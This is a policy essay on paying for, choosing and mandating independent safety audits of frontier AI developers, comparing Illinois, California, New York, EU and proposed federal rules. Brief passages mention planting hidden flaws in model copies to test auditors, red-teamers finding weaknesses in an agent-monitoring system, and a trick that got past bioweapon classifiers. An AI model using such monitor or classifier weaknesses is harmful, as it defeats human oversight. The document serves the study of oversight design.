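AI evaluation has no exact equivalent of the re-check. Two engineers can measure the same chimney, but much of an AI evaluation is judgement. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests that involve measurement, using a saved copy of the model. For the parts that rely on judgement, it could grade the same documents without seeing the first evaluator's grades. If the two disagreed, outsiders would learn that the verdict depended on the evaluator, though not which one was right.

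Another option is to test evaluators by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Whoever runs an AI audit scheme could train a hidden flaw into a copy of a model and give that copy to the evaluator. An evaluator that couldn't distinguish planted flaws from real ones would risk being caught if it left any out of its report. This would test skill as well as honesty, but only for the kinds of flaw that someone had thought to plant.

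An accuracy bonus would probably work badly for judgements. In Gujarat, the re-checkers measured pollution directly, so auditors earned more by being right. An AI evaluator paid for agreeing with a second evaluator would have an incentive to guess the second one's judgement.

### The credit rating agencies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid government-recognized credit rating agencies to grade how risky the securities were. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl writes that if an agency's employee thought a bundle didn't deserve AAA, the safest grade, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. A strict agency would have lost business immediately, whereas the penalties for lenient ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

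Scholl's article is an opinion piece, but two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support his account of the incentives. One found that, within a single rating agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged loan bundles more accurately than the team handling new business. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

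Official recognition did not correct these incentives, because the banks still chose the agency. It may have made matters worse by giving investors a reason to trust the grades. A government that licensed AI auditors but let developers choose among them would run the same risk.

### Licensed verification organisations

Fathom and its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, propose a system of that kind. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar one in 2023. As Scholl summarises it, the government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations. Developers that choose to join must get a certificate from one of these organisations, and in return they receive partial protection from legal liability. A verification organisation that fails to achieve the government's outcomes can lose its licence.

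The system is attractive because officials would not have to write detailed tests for a technology that changes every few months, and verifiers would compete to invent better ones. But because their clients are the developers, Scholl expects verifiers to compete mainly on speed and cost while enforcing the minimum the government allows. Someone who buys a building wants it to survive a fire, but a developer's customers might not object to minimal enforcement, because much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who never bought it.

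The proponents' scheme addresses this objection through licensing, since a verifier that certifies anyone who pays could lose its licence and with it its whole business. This threat works best when failures are frequent and visible. For catastrophic risks, a lenient verifier could collect fees for years before anything went wrong, and by then removing its licence would do little good. Governments may also hesitate to remove a licence. Scholl says they deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few were left, and there may be even fewer AI verifiers. In Hadfield and Clark's version, verifiers could also impose meaningful penalties on a developer without losing it as a client. According to Scholl, Fathom's version lacks this power, so a verifier's main sanction would mean losing the developer's fees.

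Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around. Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation, but this is too pessimistic, because verifiers could still compete for a place on a regulator's list. In Gujarat, more auditors applied for the assigned work than the researchers needed, even though they couldn't compete for individual plants. A regulator could remove the verifiers that did worst on re-checks or missed the most planted faults. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy, although this would require a reliable way to measure it.

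### Who pays for evaluations now?

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. It relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals, with some money from governments, including the UK institute and a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most basic level of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so this would pay for roughly 120 to 240 such audits, though METR also has to fund its research.

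METR accepts "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning free use of their models. Some free use is hard to avoid. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice expects developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access for testing. But METR also uses its tokens for research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to pay for. METR did not notice when thieves used about $600,000 worth, so the subsidy is probably large. A developer that withdrew it would hurt METR even if it withheld no documents.

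AVERI, the institute Brundage founded to promote frontier AI audits, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 and wanted $13 million to support a staff of 14. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that its donors include employees of leading AI companies. Brundage calls them "people who know where the bodies are buried" and says they want more accountability. He may be right, and a donation from an employee is not a payment from the employer. But many of these employees own shares in their companies, and an outsider can't easily tell which of them want a tough audit and which want one that makes their company look respectable. METR avoids this problem by refusing donations from such employees, though it gives up some money by doing so.

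Donors can also bias findings in the other direction. People often give to AI safety groups because they think AI is dangerous, and they might give less to an evaluator that kept finding low risk. It is somewhat reassuring that METR agreed with several of Anthropic's conclusions that risk was low.

Consultancies and accountancy firms are funded by client fees, so they can hire more staff as demand grows without seeking money from a foundation. They may also sell other services to the same developer, in which case a harsh report could cost them more than the evaluation fee.

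### Four ways to pay

| Who pays | Who would probably choose the evaluator | Main pressure on the findings |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | To be lenient enough to win the next contract |
| All large developers, through a levy | Whoever runs the fund | To avoid embarrassing the industry, but not to favour one company |
| The state | A regulator or government institute | To suit government policy, such as support for a national champion |
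| Insurers | The insurer | To find risks that could lead to claims and neglect the others |

Audited companies usually pay their auditors. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Auditors' concern for their reputation somewhat limits the harm from this conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen's clients, for example, left it after Enron, whose accounts it had audited, collapsed. But Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that reputation doesn't keep reporting reliable without a regulator, even in markets with very few firms.

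A levy comes closest to Gujarat's central pool. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund in which frontier companies would pool money, because donations are too small and unpredictable. METR's $71 million suggests donors can support one well-known evaluator, but not that they could support a whole profession. The plan would have the Frontier Model Forum start the fund with money from its founding members. This would be quick, since the Forum already brings the developers together, but the companies under evaluation would influence the budget. A compulsory levy run by an outside body would be safer.

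A smaller pool already exists in the AI Safety Fund, which developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023 and which has more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund chose a group of projects from over 100 proposals, including one by SecureBio to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Paying for new tests is easier than paying for a verdict on a company that contributed to the fund, so the fund's experience doesn't show that developers would tolerate paying for such a verdict.

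State-funded evaluators don't need developers' money, but a government that wants its companies to win an international race may not welcome bad news about them. Freedman hopes that independent verifiers could "insulate the facts" from politics. Scholl replies that vaccines are safe but have still become a political issue. A state-funded evaluator would still depend on developers for access unless the law guaranteed it.

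Insurers have the most direct reason to want an accurate evaluation, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage believes insurers could demand audits from AI developers and from businesses that rely heavily on AI, according to The Decoder. One of AVERI's donors, the AI Underwriting Company, is in the insurance business. But no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, so insurers have little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt them from a much larger one. They may also keep the evaluation private, since competitors could use the findings to set their own prices.

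Who pays the evaluator can be separated from who chooses it. A developer could pay a fixed fee to an outside body that selects the evaluator, so the evaluator would gain nothing by pleasing the developer. If a levy funded the work but each developer still picked its own evaluator, developers could keep choosing lenient ones. The experiment in Gujarat changed both who paid and who chose, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that central payment alone would have worked.

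### The conditions evaluators set for themselves

*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes that Brundage and colleagues include independence among their eight proposed principles for audits. METR's rules are more concrete. Besides refusing payment and employees' donations, METR tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses in its reports any that remain. The evaluators' joint letter of September 2026 also asked for protection from retaliation.

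Evaluators are also writing common standards. METR's *Careers* says it contributed to two for evaluation methods, STREAM and AEF-1.

Disclosure is the easiest of these conditions to meet and probably the weakest. A reader who learns that METR uses free tokens from Anthropic can't tell whether this affected METR's report. Refusing fees is better because it removes an incentive instead of leaving readers to guess its effect. A strict reading of Anthropic's rule against financial dependence would require METR to pay for the tokens it uses in its own research. METR may be able to afford this after its recent fundraising.

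None of these conditions prevents a developer from dropping an evaluator after a bad report. So far, METR does not seem to have lost much access because of its criticism. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI signed another agreement with METR the following month. However, a company can fix weaknesses in its monitoring and may be grateful to hear about them. A finding that the company should delay a profitable model would be a harder test of the relationship. Developers could commit in advance to several assessments, so that an evaluator would keep its access after an unwelcome result.

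## What do current laws and bills require?

Illinois was the first US state to pass a law requiring frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. California and New York require developers to publish their safety plans but not to let an outsider check those plans. In the European Union, developers can commit to outside testing under a voluntary code, and officials have legal powers to examine a model themselves. A bill in the US Congress would go further than any of these, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

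The last column of the table describes that bill as introduced in July 2026. "Operations" are the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Mainly developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before | The same group | Broadly the same group | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations; the Code covers only its signatories | Developers above 10²⁶ operations that, over three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI; extra duties above $5 billion and $10 billion |
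| Is an outside audit compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No | No; signatories promise outside testing, with exceptions, and the Commission can order its own evaluation | Yes, every year; a licensed verifier also reports on the largest developers at least every six months |
| What may the outsider see? | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, unredacted | No rule | No rule | Under the Code, enough to carry out the tests; the Commission's experts can get the model and its source code | Materials, records, staff and systems |
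| Who receives the full report? | The developer | No audit report exists | No audit report exists | The EU's AI Office receives the developer's own report on the model | The developer and the federal government |
| What does the public get? | A summary and a redacted copy of the audit report | The developer's framework and its reports on new models | Much the same as in California | Summaries of the developer's framework and report, where these help to assess or reduce the risk | Summaries and redacted copies of the reports |
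| What may the developer redact? | Whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | The same | Broadly the same | Whatever would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information | Much the same as in Illinois, plus its "risk-prevention mechanisms" |

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call Illinois the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), whistleblower protections and the requirement to file a disclosure statement with the state take effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later. A company that becomes large enough to need an audit after that has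 90 days to hire an auditor.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the law on safety frameworks. The developer must publish and follow a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, such as setting danger thresholds, protecting model weights and managing the risks of models it uses only internally. The law sets no minimum for how strict the thresholds must be, so a developer with a weak framework can pass by following it. Homewood and colleagues would call this a compliance review, not an adequacy review.

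The auditor must still do more than check whether the developer kept its promises. The report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework. The auditor must also consider whether the developer made materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the same part of the law bans. If an auditor found an error like the one in Anthropic's staff survey, where the company had counted a missing answer as a "no", the auditor would have to judge whether the error was material. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

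The developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published with redactions. The law doesn't mention interviewing staff or running tests on a model. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, a developer could reply that neither is a "material", and nobody is responsible for settling the dispute. The developer may also ban copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on company premises.

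Under Illinois law, the developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the auditor still depends on the developer for next year's contract. The law also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an evaluator that relies on a developer's free tokens, as METR does, could serve as an auditor. Illinois doesn't license auditors, but it requires them to be competent and to have experience working with experts in frontier safety.

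Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law firm Cooley describes this as providing the audit report to the state, without the law's qualifier "redacted." Officials who ask for the report are also entitled only to a redacted version. The law exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected that officials might sometimes have one, but they didn't give officials a specific right to demand it.

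This weakens the limits on redaction. The developer may redact only what is "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests, and must describe and justify each redaction. A developer that removed an embarrassing test result and called it a trade secret would break the law. But the attorney general would have to suspect this from the redacted text alone, then use general legal powers to get the original. The developer must keep the original for as long as the model is on the market plus five years.

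A developer that skips the audit, publishes a defective document or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, so publicity would probably worry it more.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as modelled largely on SB 53 and New York's law. California also makes large developers publish a framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can report that.

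Illinois took its redaction rule from California, where a developer must describe what kind of material it redacted and why, and keep the full text for five years. The developer can leave out of this description any detail that would defeat the purpose of the redaction. Anthropic could write "we removed a paragraph about training data to protect a trade secret", and readers would know what kind of evidence is missing. It could also write something much vaguer and argue that more detail would reveal the secret. An auditor will read the unredacted text in Illinois, but California doesn't require anyone outside the company to read it.

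Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the auditors themselves. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let developers gain some protection against lawsuits by getting certified by private bodies that the attorney general had approved. This is close to the licensing scheme that Fathom proposes. AB 1405, in its original form, would have set up a state register of AI auditors. Neither version required frontier developers to commission an audit, so the bills would have improved the supply of auditors without creating much demand for them.

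New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law, requiring developers to have a framework, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. Cooley notes that developers must also register, name contacts for officials and help pay to run the scheme, requirements that Illinois later adopted. These give New York a list of companies and some money to supervise them, but the law does not provide for an auditor.

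Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws together amount to a national standard, since the leading developers will operate in all three states. This is probably right for published frameworks. A developer will not write a separate framework for each state, and once an auditor has examined the framework for Illinois, people in the other two states can read the result too.

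### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of a whole society or market. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it may use its own staff for all of this.

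The promise of outside testing comes from the Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Most of the large American developers signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused. Signatories agree that qualified independent evaluators will test their models for systemic risk, with two exceptions:

- **A similar model:** the developer can skip outside testing if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process.
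- **No evaluator available:** the developer can go ahead if it looked early enough, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

Both exceptions are reasonable but could become routine. The developer makes the first judgement about whether two models are equally safe. Because there are few qualified evaluators, a company that searches in good faith could still find none available in the month before a release.

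The European Commission's powers do not depend on the Code. It can demand documents from any developer the Act covers. If the documents don't show whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

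These experts would be much closer to bank examiners than METR is. But they work for the Commission, and the Act requires everyone who applies it to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The public might learn only that the Commission had closed a case or fined someone.

The Act has separate, better-known rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must have some of these systems assessed before selling them. According to Cooley, Vietnam goes further by requiring audits and independent testing of systems it classes as high-risk, both before deployment and after significant changes.

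### One failed safeguard in three places

Suppose a developer promises in its published framework that its classifiers will block at least 95% of requests for help with biological weapons. The company later tests the classifiers and finds that they block only 85% of such requests, letting 30 of 200 through. Nobody has been hurt. The company is large enough for all these laws to apply, and it has signed the EU's Code.

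In Illinois, from 2028, the yearly auditor should find the test results in the company's records and must then decide whether the shortfall is a "material deviation" from the framework. If it is, the report must describe and explain it and include any recommendations the auditor has for improvement. If the company receives the report on 1 October, it must publish a redacted version by 31 October. It can properly remove the trick that got past the classifiers. It might also try to remove the 85% figure, which would be harder to justify. State officials would receive the same redacted text as everyone else, perhaps many months after the tests.

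Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but a failed test that harmed nobody normally falls outside the definition, so the company wouldn't have to report it sooner on that basis. An employee could alert the state sooner. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, and the law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. The auditor doesn't have this protection, because the law defines a "covered employee" as an employee responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, which most naturally means the developer's own staff. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement may therefore have fewer ways to alert the state than the developer's employees do.

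In California, a company that fails to follow its framework has broken the law, and it may not publicly claim that it complied. But perhaps nobody outside the company would ever know. It doesn't have to announce a bad test result as soon as it gets one, though a summary might appear with its next new model. An outside evaluator might discover the problem, but what it could publish would depend on its contract. Employees in California who work on catastrophic risk can go to the attorney general with legal protection, and in this case they are the state's best source of information.

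In the EU, the AI Office would be most likely to learn the details. Signatories send it a full report on each model and attach outside evaluators' reports as far as confidentiality allows. If a later test seriously undermines the developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, the developer must update its report. The Office could then ask for the test records or have its own experts repeat the 200 requests. The public would get at most a summary, and the developer may leave out the 85%.

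So officials would probably see more in the EU than in Illinois, while the public would probably read more in Illinois. If the company's test had been badly designed and the classifiers were much worse than it indicated, only the EU has a clear legal power to send someone in to run a better test.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require all large developers to have a yearly compliance audit. This requirement's wording is very close to that of Illinois, but auditors would have access to staff and systems as well as materials. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

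The federal bill counts a company's spending on AI, which Illinois does not. A start-up that had earned $100 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI would not have to undergo the Illinois audit but would have to undergo the federal one. Including spending makes sense because some of the companies that take the greatest risks may have few customers.

Under the bill, "adequate" means that a developer has reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is much harder to judge than whether a company followed its own rules. A verifier would have to compare, say, faster medical research with a small chance of a pandemic, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree. A very useful model could also pass with a level of risk that would be unacceptable in a less useful one.

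The verifier would report at least every six months, and the procedure leaves the developer little control over what the government learns:

1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. It must describe any important limit on its access.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix the problems.
3. The verifier has seven days to state whether those plans are good enough.
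4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its response, including the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If the verifier's view changes between reports, for instance because a model has acquired a new ability, the verifier must file a supplement within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. The verifier could also refer violations directly to the US attorney general.

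The bill would give an official the final word on some redactions, which none of the state laws does. The Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could challenge a redaction in a verifier's report as too broad, but a journalist or rival researcher could not. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to rule on the challenge and could read the full text in private. The European Medicines Agency's procedure is similar, but it doesn't require an official to object first. The bill is less clear about the yearly compliance audits. One clause has the developer send the government a redacted report, while another requires it to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

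Under the bill, developers would still choose their verifier. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a proper fix. Victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue the verifier, because the bill grants it immunity except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This immunity might persuade more firms to enter a small market, but it would also protect careless verifiers from having to pay damages.

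The penalties are heavier than in Illinois. A developer could owe up to $1 million for each day a violation continued, or $365 million over a year. The verification rules would come later than the audits. Officials would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and the first assessments would be due a year after a verifier with spare capacity received a licence.

As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This would probably prevent the Illinois audit from starting, although the word "new" could be read as exempting older laws. The ban on state rules would take effect when the bill became law, while the federal audits would start up to a year later. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, Illinois could be unable to require an audit for several months in 2028 before the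 federal audits began.

### OpenAI's support and the bill's prospects

In September OpenAI backed the bill's requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outsiders to assess developers' work. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, announced the support at a meeting with lawmakers, but a spokesperson said the company had not endorsed the whole bill. The yearly audit would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is more than the company has since agreed to voluntarily.

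The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and its sponsors may now be splitting, mostly over state laws. On 19 November Trahan outlined a new version that would override weaker state rules but leave stricter ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). She had not published the text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Her version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors.

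Delay favours Trahan, because Democrats won both chambers in November and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. In late November Obernolte still hoped to meet that deadline with an AI bill from the summer, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill it describes would give CAISI a statutory basis and $100 million a year until 2029. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does neither, so he may have meant the broader draft that he and Trahan published in June. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and he too wants to let states go further.

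### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

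A company could therefore appoint an auditor under the accord, give it very little to read and keep the report private without breaking any law. The accord also does not exempt developers from the Illinois audit. Illinois will let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules only if it *requires* independent audits that are at least roughly as demanding.

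### The auditor's right to publish

None of these American laws or bills lets an auditor publish its own findings. In Illinois the developer publishes the summary, decides what to cut, and may bind the auditor to confidentiality. If the summary played down a serious failure, readers could detect this only from what remained of the report, and the auditor could correct it publicly only if its contract allowed that. Under the FRONTIER Act the verifier could complain to the government but not to the public.

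METR already has stronger publication rights at Anthropic. The Illinois law doesn't forbid such terms, so an auditor in a strong bargaining position could ask for them. But a developer that must hire an auditor by January 2028 can choose which one, so it has little reason to pick a firm that insists on these rights.

The EU's Code comes closest to giving evaluators a right to publish. Signatories promise to give some independent evaluators free access for testing after a model's release, and not to retaliate against them for publishing what they find. The evaluators must act responsibly and follow the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 business days unless there is an exceptional reason, such as that publishing would materially increase the risk. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes a firm deadline like this in its own policy promises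 to outside researchers. The Code protects the publication of what evaluators discover by testing the model, but gives nobody a right to publish the developer's internal documents.

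## Should independent audits be mandatory?

A developer with strong safeguards has a good reason to invite an auditor, because a favourable report sets it apart from its competitors. If that reason were enough to persuade every such developer, the public could treat any refusal as a bad sign and would gain little from a law requiring audits. The case for mandatory audits therefore depends partly on how much people can learn from a developer's refusal.

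### What silence reveals

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the basic theory in 1981. They wrote about sellers who know more about their products than buyers do, but the reasoning also fits developers and audits.

Suppose five developers have safety quality from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each knows its own quality and can prove it by publishing an audit. The public doesn't know which developer is which, so it values every silent one at the average of all those that stay silent. If audits are free, silence unravels:

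1. While all five are silent, the public values each at 3, so developers 5 and 4 publish.
2. The remaining three have an average of 2, so developer 3 publishes.
3. The last two have an average of 1.5, so developer 2 publishes.
4. Only developer 1 is left, and its silence reveals its quality.

A mandate would add nothing here. But suppose an audit leaves a developer 1.2 units worse off because of staff time, delay and the risk of leaks. Developer 5 still publishes, since 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 is more than 3. The other four now average 2.5, so developer 4 publishes too, since it gets 2.8. The remaining three average 2. Developer 3 would get only 1.8 by publishing, so it stays silent. Developers 2 and 1 do the same, and the public can no longer tell the most dangerous developer from a middling one.

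Public expectations can change this result. If people already expected developer 3 to publish, they would value a silent developer at 1.5, and developer 3 would publish because doing so would get it 1.8. A strong norm could therefore lead one more developer to publish without a law. Developer 2 would still stay silent, because publishing would get it only 0.8.

The public also learns less from a silence that might have an innocent explanation. Suppose audits are free again, but half the developers at each level of quality cannot find an evaluator, and the public doesn't know which half. The silent group then includes some good developers, and its average quality is about 2.6. A developer of quality 2 will now stay silent even if it could publish an audit for free, and the public will value the worst developers at about 2.6 instead of 1.

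If developers can choose an audit's scope, they can hide a weakness and still publish the report. A developer that scores 5 for its weapons safeguards and 1 for its control of internal AI agents can commission an audit of the safeguards alone. The report will accurately show an excellent result, and readers won't know whether the auditor ran out of time to examine the agents or the developer refused to let it. If a developer can also withdraw unannounced after seeing the findings, as in METR's four-company pilot, the public can't tell whether a company never took part or withdrew because it disliked the result.

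The theory also assumes that developers profit from looking safe. If customers care only about a model's price and capabilities, its developer has little reason to publish even a free audit.

### Who takes part now

Most of the large American developers accept some outside testing. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, announced agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The table adds two of the voluntary projects from earlier sections.

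| Developer | CAISI agreement by May 2026 | Named in METR's four-company pilot | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Meta | Not listed | Yes | None known |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | None known |
| xAI | Yes | No | None known |

No Chinese developer appears in any of the three columns. The "No" entries for Microsoft and xAI could mean that they withdrew from the pilot or never joined it.

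A "Yes" can mean very different amounts of scrutiny. Hatheway notes that CAISI concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company could have an agreement with CAISI without letting an outsider examine how it controls its own AI agents. Fewer companies have accepted checks on their own conduct, and by May 2025 only two had promised outside compliance reviews.

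### The case for a mandate

The developers with the most to hide gain the most from refusing an audit, and a voluntary system lets them refuse. Opponents can point out that a law might add few participants, since nearly all the large American developers already appear in the table. But a law could require existing participants to show much more, and stop them from choosing only the subjects on which they expect to do well.

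Supporters also argue that competition discourages caution, because a developer that delays a release for an audit may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a similar argument about safety measures in general. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace. It concludes that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

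A mandate removes this competitive disadvantage only among the companies it covers, which may not include foreign competitors. Competition is also a much better reason to require audits before release, which could delay a model for weeks, than to require an annual audit like the one in Illinois, which need not delay any release.

The third argument is that developers can revise their promises. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. In the second version, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, but in the third it made some commitments depend on what competitors do. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always have revised the policy, but accepts that the company is responsible for the impression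 that it had bound itself.

Revisions can also improve a policy. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the April version gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thinks it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but fears that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A law would be harder to change than a company policy, though a government can stop enforcing a law without changing it.

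### When Anthropic must seek a review

Anthropic says it will "work toward" public outside review of its risk reports, but its policy requires a review only when the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated AI research and the public version is "significantly redacted". A version is significantly redacted if a reader couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with the conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, responsible scaling officer, board and trust can each decide that this is the case. The trust can also request a review when neither condition applies.

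Under Anthropic's policy, a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold needs no review unless the trust asks for one. In August, Anthropic estimated that it was just below the threshold, so the policy didn't require a review. Anthropic let METR review the report anyway, but a company under more pressure might not.

The terms are much better once a review is required. Anthropic gives reviewers the report, redacted only where the law or its legal rights require it, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may criticise Anthropic's conduct and must keep only confidential information secret, though this includes a model's architecture, cost and size. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. Lawmakers could copy most of these terms but require reviews based on a trigger that doesn't depend on the developer's own estimate.

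### The case against a mandate

Auditors need a standard to check against, and frontier AI safety doesn't have a mature one. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing risk reports, and calls its own approach an experiment. If a law set a poor standard now, developers might spend years meeting it while the risks changed.

Supporters reply that other industries didn't wait for mature science either, and that requiring audits would create demand for better standards. This argument is persuasive only if officials can update the standard easily. Legislators could start with audits of questions that don't need a settled science of AI risk, such as whether a developer followed its own framework and gave the auditor what the auditor asked for.

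There are also few qualified auditors. Hatheway says nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, which pays more than universities can. But a mandate would not require a huge number of people. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks. About six people working full time could do one assessment of that size each year for each of ten developers. Covering four subjects in the same depth would take about 24 people, and putting a team of six inside every company would take 60. The shortage therefore limits how deep audits can go more than whether they can happen.

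A compulsory audit could also make people trust a developer too much, because they may assume it has passed a safety test when an auditor has only checked its paperwork. This happened with New York City's law on hiring software. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes early news reports that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", although the law only made them publish some statistics. An AI auditor could reduce the danger by stating next to its conclusion what it could not check, though headlines usually leave such limits out.

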